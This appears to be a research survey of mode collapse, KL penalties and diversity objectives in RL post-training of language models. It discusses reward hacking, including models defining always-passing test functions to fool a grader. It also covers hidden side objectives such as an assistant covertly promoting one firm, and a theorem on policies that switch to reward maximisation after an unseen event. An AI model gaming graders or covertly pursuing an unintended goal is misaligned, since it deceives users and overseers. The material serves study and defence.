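Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by its estimated remaining benefit and skips problems with almost none. It builds on W-RF, an existing method that gives less weight to correct answers and more to wrong ones. Each cell below shows pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
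| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Stopping after five epochs recovered much of the lost pass@256 and kept most of the gain in pass@1. BBG did slightly better, although its ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. A policy-gradient method without W-RF's reweighting lost more pass@256, which fell to 68.7% on OlympiadBench.

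These results weaken the claim that RLVR adds nothing new, since the total can fall despite real gains. They don't show that the policy keeps several ways of solving each problem, because pass@k doesn't measure that.

### Losing the first step of a solution

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, directly measured the loss of alternative solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, to reach a target, such as 24. A program can list every valid solution, so they knew which ones a model never found. They counted solutions that differ only in the order of addition or multiplication as the same.

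They examined two small Qwen2.5 models, one trained with PPO and the other with GRPO. The last column gives the average share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per puzzle.

| Model and training step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
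| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

The untrained PPO model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Early training fixed that and more than tripled the share of solutions found. Later training removed almost all of this gain while accuracy rose. The rise and fall fit Chen and colleagues' account of early gains followed by overtraining. Even on the 58 puzzles that the model could solve at both steps 50 and 275, the share of solutions found fell from 56% to 29%.

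Zhou and Li then asked where in the answer the alternatives disappeared. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, so that all solutions beginning "4 ×" form one group. The chance of solving a puzzle with a solution from a given group is the chance of choosing that opening times the chance of finishing correctly from there, and training could have reduced either.

Training mainly reduced the variety of openings. The researchers took valid solutions written by the solver and calculated their probability early and late in training. Under PPO, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operation fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, a factor of about 90 in probability, while that of later tokens fell by only 0.28 nats. Under GRPO, the figures were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. The usual KL penalty, a reverse KL, gives little weight to openings the model has largely stopped using.

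The late PPO model could still finish many solutions when Zhou and Li supplied openings it had abandoned. They started its answer with a short phrase and an opening such as "4 ×", which raised its rate of completing a solution from the chosen group from 1.8% to 21.2%. For 28 groups that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, the completion rate with a supplied opening was 53%, compared with 48% at step 50. Supplying an opening helps somewhat, because the solver offers only openings that lead to a solution. But the model did better with the same help late in training than early on, so it had not lost the ability to finish these solutions.

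The likely cause is the feedback loop that entropy bonuses were meant to prevent. If an opening does slightly poorly at first, the policy samples it less often, so training rarely reinforces the successful outputs it could lead to.

Outputs narrow similarly on ordinary mathematics problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the SimpleRL recipe barely changed its average pass@64 over six benchmarks, from 75.4% to 76.0%. But the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats, and the share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 78% to 44%. In one problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final number in ten of its 59 correct answers, while the trained model never did so in 64 attempts.

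Zhou and Li found no such narrowing in Olmo 3. Between fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, its pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%, and its entropy at the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. This is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that most of the Think models' loss came during fine-tuning. The measures also differ, since Karouzos and colleagues looked at final answers and Zhou and Li looked at the calculations leading to them.

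Fine-tuned models can still produce diverse outputs. When Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on one solution per Countdown puzzle, it found 47% of the solutions to new puzzles, and with eight solutions per puzzle it found 77%. The late GRPO model found 27%, though it was more accurate. The number of solutions per training puzzle can evidently affect diversity more than whether a training stage uses rewards.

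### Repetition in widely used models

Measurements on widely used models show strong repetition, but most don't include a version of the model from before post-training, so they don't show what caused it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They drew 50 answers to each request and compared their embeddings. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from one model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

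The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Unrelated answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues now present that range only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

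Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and a language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. In Jiang and colleagues' data, from 43 other models, the figure was 90.2%. Among the 617 of Schaeffer and colleagues' answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

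This is clear evidence of concentration, but people also compare time to a river, and neither team collected usable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested.

Tests with a known correct distribution don't need a human baseline. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options. They gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the gap between the leading option and its rivals exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the failure to post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. Gemma-3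 resembles the holiday assistant in that four cities make up 75% of its answers when it names cities, according to the LessWrong post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*.

### Recovering variety without retraining

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to produce others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this by asking for several answers in one reply, each with a stated probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, its stated probabilities were within 0.12 nats (KL divergence) of the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

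Rewording a request for a single answer has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, including one that asked the model to avoid the most likely metaphor. All five raised embedding diversity. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

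In Countdown, asking the late PPO model for a different valid method added only 1.4 percentage points to the share of solutions it found. Zhou and Li got a larger gain by blending the later layers of the final model with the same layers from step 50, which raised the share from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two versions raised it to 21.1%, but average accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.1%.

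Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before the answer. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers, and diversity did not recover. They concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, though this was the only such change they tested. Supplying "4 ×" to the Countdown model was also such a change, and it brought back solutions the model had stopped producing.

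## Concentration on a hidden side objective

A policy's answers can stay varied in wording, and even in topic, while nearly all of them serve one goal its designers did not intend. Suppose a larger version of the holiday assistant recommends 500 destinations equally often, and one firm owns 50 of them. After training, it recommends only those 50, still equally often and still including beaches, cities and ski resorts. Ten answers to one prompt now contain 9.1 different destinations on average, compared with 9.9 before, so a developer who counted destinations would probably not notice the change.

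In ordinary semantic mode collapse, the answers become alike, as when the assistant always recommends Lisbon. Here the effective number of destinations is still 50. The concentration shows up only if someone groups the destinations by owner, which puts every answer in one class. Semantic entropy can't reveal a side objective unless the rule for grouping outputs happens to reflect it.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild real case that OpenAI reported. Training rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors in its "nerdy" persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

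### Why the penalties might not prevent it

The argument that entropy bonuses and KL penalties can't prevent this concentration rests on three claims: a goal defines a set of outputs that serve it, the reference policy already produces outputs in that set fairly often, and neither the bonus nor the penalty distinguishes that set from any other equally likely set.

The claim about the penalties holds exactly in this example, because swapping the firm's 50 destinations for any other 50 leaves both entropy and KL unchanged. As with the earlier collapse from ten places to one, always recommending the firm's resorts adds 2.30 nats of KL and removes 2.30 nats of entropy, and slightly more varied wording can make up the lost entropy. A KL limit of 1 nat would still let the firm's share reach 69%. The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expresses a similar intuition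 about reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It suggests that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but barely restrains plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to a blatant hack.

Some goals can be judged from a single answer, such as recommending one of the firm's resorts. If the goal is to make a user book eventually, success depends on the whole conversation and on what the user does next. The relevant set then contains conversations, and its probability under the reference can be much smaller. If each of 20 answers independently favours the firm 10% of the time, making all 20 do so requires a KL divergence of at least 46 nats from the reference. If instead one reference conversation in 1,000 promotes the firm throughout, always imitating that kind of conversation requires only 6.9 nats, however long it lasts.

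The reference probability also varies greatly between goals. Flattery and long answers are common in ordinary text, whereas code that exploits a particular flaw in a grading program may be extremely rare. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the effect of this probability by removing all examples of hacking from the supervised fine-tuning data. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. This result supports the claim that a side objective needs some appreciable probability under the reference to emerge, and shows that developers can sometimes remove that probability.

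The argument also requires a reason for training to favour the set. When β is small, a slight reward advantage is enough. With β = 0.001, if every answer that recommends the firm's resorts earns 0.01 more than the rest, the share of such answers in the target distribution rises from 10% to 99.96%. With no advantage, it stays at 10%.

Actual training can depart from that target in either direction. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. Its answers had only two digits, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem. Before training, the wrong answer had an average of 12.8% of the two accepted answers' combined probability across problems. The target distribution would keep that share the same.

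Without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. It ended at 16.0% when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, but results varied so much between runs that the share may not have changed. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points in the same situation. The problems influence one another because they share a network. A problem that accepts a wrong answer tends to make that answer more likely on other problems, and a problem that rejects it tends to make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

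A preference for one firm's resorts, rewarded on many kinds of request, resembles the wrong answer accepted on every problem. The comparison is loose because the experiment used identical two-digit strings and a network with about 100,000 parameters. The experiment also shows that a KL penalty can preserve unwanted behavior. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a KL coefficient of 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

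### Staying close to an imitator

The usual reference policy imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes even a tight KL limit less reassuring than it looks. Here τ is the people's behaviour, π₀ is the imitator and π is the trained policy. Training the imitator to predict people's text makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(π ‖ π₀) small. The designers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but the other two don't guarantee this because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

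In the earlier example of an action that people never take but the imitator takes 1% of the time, KL(τ ‖ π₀) is only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats. The imitator therefore looks nearly perfect by the measure that training uses, even though KL(π₀ ‖ τ) is infinite.

Such errors are hard to avoid in situations the imitator has not seen. A careful imitator has to assign some probability to many different actions there, including ones people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then search among those actions for the ones that earn the most reward.

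Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the people's actions and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. It then updates these weights on the people's actions. Let K(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something, and let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy whose expected reward comes as close to the maximum as one likes and whose total KL from the imitator, in bits, is less than

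K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d.

Here U is the goal the policy maximises, u is a number specifying how good a plan it should look for, and d is a small constant.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to maximising U. The copy's extra instructions take at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum above, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. The two programs make the same predictions before E, so no amount of data from before E can separate them. When E happens, programs that switch therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it, so the KL is at most Δ bits.

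For the holiday assistant, E might be the first request after a certain date. The assistant could imitate people until then, saving its KL budget, and promote the firm from then on. The bound does not include the length of the later conversations or the amount of training data. More training data matters only because it makes simple events that have never happened rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

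The theorem is more worrying when Δ is small. A budget of 20 nats covers about 29 bits of extra instructions. If describing the goal and the event took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and the theorem would not apply to smaller budgets. It also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, and it is worrying only where near-maximal reward would be a bad outcome.

### A teacher that stops talking

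To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversations with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. A separate classifier scored the positive sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped the policy from learning or became negligible once the policy found a rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over a whole 256-token conversation.

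With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once both speakers have been silent a few times, Mixtral predicts more silence. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty lines, and later ones added almost no KL. It also used some of the budget once to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy used the same strategy but could not reliably keep the student silent.

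Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens halved the average KL per token but did not make the behaviour more normal. Empty lines were about as frequent as before at a total KL of 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low KL per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy has changed little.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the policy named first.

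| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores an unhappy student. If they are right, the policy was further from the people than from the model imitating them, but they did not measure this.

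The experiment supports the idea that a policy can make a lasting change while incurring the KL penalty only once. It doesn't show a hidden side objective, since anyone who reads the transcripts will notice the silence. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not confirm every step of their theory. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. They add that no practical model is a Solomonoff inductor and that both their reference model and their training were too weak to show the full failure.

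### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It considers every model in a set that remains plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models of human travel agents would promote the firm in 2%, 1% and 0% of answers, the pessimistic imitator uses 0%. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a person for help.

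If the set of plausible models contains the true model of the people being imitated, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than those people do. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the people. The true model stays in the set with high probability if the plausibility threshold is low enough.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might miss a plausible possibility. In theory, the imitator asks for help less over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Staying close to people would also limit how far the policy could surpass them.

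### Rare answers with extreme rewards

A KL budget can also fail because of errors in the reward, even if the reference is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true quality plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−3 under the reference. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Errors above a million give the same gain if they occur once in 100,000 answers, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, the average can become arbitrarily large while KL shrinks towards zero. True quality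 hardly changes because almost all answers stay the same.

With a lighter tail, such as a probability of e^−t, either version of this strategy would require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

KL takes the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so very large ratios add little to the penalty if they apply to few answers. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence is about 100,000 for errors above 1,000 and 100 million for errors above a million, so it would penalise the more extreme strategy more heavily.

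Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search found high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that making the best one appear in 1% of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A checker that awards only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed rewards.

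With a heavy-tailed error, one answer in 100,000 serves the unintended goal and the rest look normal, which is almost the opposite of the firm's takeover of the holiday assistant. A review of a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss the rare answer, but it would easily detect a firm that owns every destination.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured the more ordinary effect of reward errors, which they call overoptimisation. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

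d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n quality peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats. The small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the peak.

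Independent noise alone would not make quality peak and then decline. If the score is quality plus normal noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the score is an increase in quality, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better in the training data, but not at the lengths the policy eventually reaches. Length then becomes a side objective, even though the answers may cover every topic.

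Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or reduced the decline. A KL penalty did not raise the quality achieved at a given KL. It mainly made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop overoptimisation.

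In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large a KL budget the preference data can justify. In their model, the gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons. The predicted dependence on M fitted the results well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, but with the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost equally well. For these tests, they selected or reweighted samples and did not train policies.

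Their analysis suggests a budget of about ln(pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, that is about 8 nats. The holiday assistant needs only 2.30 nats to recommend the firm's resorts every time. A budget that makes good use of the preference data can therefore leave ample room for a side objective.

### When a KL penalty does stop exploitation

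KL penalties work much better against behaviour that the reference model almost never produces, because even a large KL budget keeps sufficiently rare events uncommon. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader accepted any function that ran without an error. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it defined a test that always passed and its solution was wrong. The table gives results in per cent under the training prompt and under one that forbade hacking.

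| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, anti-hacking prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 40.7 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty under default prompt only | 44.2 | 44.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The ordinary penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, eliminated hacking but also most of the gain in accuracy. The method in the last row trains the model under one system prompt and applies the KL penalty only to its answers without a system prompt. It prevented hacking and kept nearly all the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the model's default behaviour discourages hacks everywhere, so training seldom samples and reinforces them. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, but the difference in hacking is far too large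 to be due to chance.

The target distribution alone may not explain this success. If a hack earned a reward 1 higher than a failed answer, its odds would still rise by a factor of about 500 million, as in the summarisation example with the same coefficient. The penalty probably helped by keeping the policy from finding the hack often enough to learn it. That protection could fail in a longer run or one with more exploration.

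In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a KL penalty didn't help. A language model supplied the reward, a stronger model judged the results, and policies trained with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking. One possible reason for the difference is that the reference policy is more likely to produce text that flatters or misleads a judge than to produce a fake test function. The two experiments also differ in their models and rewards, and the comparison of coefficients doesn't establish each policy's KL divergence from the reference.

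*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strict penalty limits what the policy can achieve when the reference is weak, while loosening the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

### Finding a side objective

Once destinations are labelled by owner, a few answers are enough to expose the holiday assistant. Under the reference, the probability that ten independent answers all favour the firm is 10^−10. Even a search through 10,000 equally common attributes would produce such a result by accident with probability at most one in a million. The difficulty is in thinking to include ownership among the attributes searched.

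*IR³* (2026) tries to recover the objective from the policy's behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. It splits this reward into a clean part and a part that reflects hacking. Developers can then retrain the policy on the clean part alone or penalise the other part. This works only if the split is correct, and a preference for one firm could be mistaken for good taste.

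A LessWrong reader of Cohen and colleagues proposed comparing high-level summaries of outputs, reasoning that strange behaviour with a low KL would still have a strange summary. The teacher's silence would stand out in a summary, but the firm's resorts might not, because "recommends a beach holiday" is a normal summary.

An independent measure of quality can show that something is wrong without identifying the hidden objective. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model, and Zhao and colleagues used correct tests that the policy could not alter. The training reward cannot replace such a measure, because it can stay high when accuracy is low. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their checker that removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing wrong answers specific to single problems gave 90.9%. The gap grew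 to 38 points at a higher learning rate, but the checker's own reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the model already makes the errors a checker accepts across many prompts.

Developers can penalise hacks directly if they can recognise them during training. In *Countdown-Code*, stronger penalties reduced one model's hacking on two sets of programming problems not used in training, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. Such a penalty requires a detector for the particular hack, so it can't help with a side objective nobody has identified.

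Tests also need to cover the contexts in which the policy learned. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The fine-tuned model mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Adding a KL penalty on the model's default behaviour cut the rate under other prompts to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose to 61.0%. A tester who tried only the other prompts would have concluded that the preference had almost disappeared.

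## Training objectives defined over meaning

A bonus on semantic entropy, H(Z), rewards a policy for spreading its answers over different meanings, but not for varying their wording. It can guarantee a lower bound on semantic entropy, which an ordinary entropy bonus can't do in long text. The bound holds only for the chosen partition (the rule that sorts answers into meaning classes), and only to the extent that a classifier applies that rule correctly.

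### What a bonus on semantic entropy guarantees

With a bonus of weight α, the objective for one prompt is J(π) = E[R(Y)] + α H(Z). If the reward depends only on meaning, so every answer in class c has reward r(c), the optimal policy gives the class a probability proportional to exp(r(c)/α), regardless of how many phrasings it has. Two equally rewarded meanings therefore get equal probability, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus split them 99% to 1% in the earlier example. Soft Preference Learning and MARA don't correct for the number of phrasings, because they work on whole strings.

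Nonsense also loses its advantage, as long as the partition puts all of it in one class. With α at 0.001, a correct class with a reward of 1 is e^1,000 times as likely as a nonsense class with a reward of 0. If the classifier instead treats each meaningless string as a new meaning, nonsense regains its full advantage.

The floor comes from comparing two policies. Suppose m meanings can each earn a reward within g of the maximum, R_max. A policy that chooses evenly among them scores at least R_max − g + α ln m. The optimal policy scores at least as much, and its average reward can't exceed R_max, so

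H(Z) ≥ ln m − g/α.

If ten holiday destinations earn equal rewards, the guaranteed minimum semantic entropy is 2.30 nats and the optimal policy produces all ten. With α at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.001 lowers that minimum to 1.30 nats, or 3.7 effective destinations, and a gap of 0.0023 lowers it to zero. A semantic bonus is therefore as sensitive to small reward gaps as an entropy bonus or KL penalty of the same weight. A developer who needs a fixed minimum could keep adjusting α until the policy meets it, as Jin and colleagues did for token entropy.

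Classifier errors weaken the floor further. Let L be the label that the classifier gives an answer whose true class is Z. Training can only reward H(L), and

H(Z) ≥ H(L) − H(L|Z).

The last term measures how much the classifier splits a single meaning into several labels. If the classifier spreads Lisbon answers evenly over ten labels, the policy can receive the full 2.30 nats while recommending only Lisbon. A classifier error that is rare before training can become common, because the outputs that trigger it receive more reward.

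### Multiplying quality by difference

A policy-gradient update that raises H(Z) is equivalent to giving each answer a bonus of −ln p(c), where c is the answer's class, so answers with rarer meanings get larger bonuses. Most practical methods also reward rarity but measure it differently.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or DARLING. The policy samples eight answers to each prompt, and a small trained classifier labels each pair as equivalent or different. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. DARLING multiplies this score by the answer's quality and subtracts the group's average to get the advantage. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

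Suppose a traveller asks for a city on the coast, and the policy samples four answers. Two recommend Lisbon in different words, one recommends Porto, and one recommends Cusco, which is far inland. If quality is 1 for a coastal city and 0 otherwise, the results for the batch are as follows.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity score | Product | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
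| "Go to Lisbon" | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| "Try visiting Lisbon" | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| "Go to Porto" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.42 | +0.25 |
| "Go to Cusco" | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.75 |

Porto's advantage is now five times that of either Lisbon answer. Cusco gets no reward for being unusual, because its quality is zero. If the diversity score were added to quality instead of multiplied by it, a batch of four wrong answers would reinforce the rarer ones. Multiplication gives all four a reward of zero, so that batch has no effect.

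This reward is also much less sensitive to quality gaps than a KL target. In large batches, an answer in class c with quality r(c) receives an average reward of r(c)(1 − p(c)). Without a KL penalty, training converges to a point where this average is the same for every class that still appears. Two meanings with qualities of 1.0 and 0.9 then get about 53% and 47% of the answers, whereas the KL target with β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100 times as likely. The drawback is that a meaning with half the quality of its only rival would still get a third of the answers.

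Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. In the table, the win rate is measured against GPT-4 Turbo's answers and adjusted for length, and the count of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench. GRPO-Unlikeliness is an earlier method that raises the reward for answers to which the policy assigns low probability.

| Training | Win rate, 8B (%) | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B (%) | Distinct answers, 70B |
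|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 3.53 | 69.5 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the smaller model lost more than half of its distinct answers under GRPO. Li and colleagues did not test a token-entropy bonus, but GRPO-Unlikeliness is similar, since raising sequence entropy also means rewarding improbable strings more. GRPO-Unlikeliness recovered some of the lost variety, though less than DARLING did, and its win rates were lower than GRPO's.

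The classifier used in training and the one used for scoring learned from the same human annotations, so they may share mistakes, which makes the diversity figures less independent of training. Much of the gain also depends on leaving out the division by the standard deviation. When the division was included, the smaller model produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

On competition mathematics, Li and colleagues used a second classifier that compares solution strategies, and they omitted the KL penalty. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DARLING reached an average pass@1 of 26.9% and pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

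*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to images. It sorts the images generated for a prompt into visually similar clusters and adds a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the cluster. If the four travel answers were images, the bonus would be 1.41 for each Lisbon answer and 2 each for Porto and Cusco. The method also replaces the usual KL penalty, which is weakest in the first third of the steps from noise to image because the noise is greatest there, even though those steps account for about two thirds of the change in diversity. The method produced 13% to 18% more semantic diversity than its baseline at the same quality, and as with perceptual entropy, the gain came from measuring differences between pictures.

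### Choosing rare good answers as preferred examples

Preference training can reward rarity through the choice of examples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how DPO selects its pairs. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, works in three steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
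2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold sets the width of both groups.
3. Prefer the most unusual answer in the top group, and reject the most common one in the bottom group.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 10%, DivPO can use any answer scoring at least 0.9 as the preferred example. It would then choose a rare recommendation of Kyoto at 0.91 over a common recommendation of Lisbon at 0.95. With a threshold of zero, DivPO is the same as DPO.

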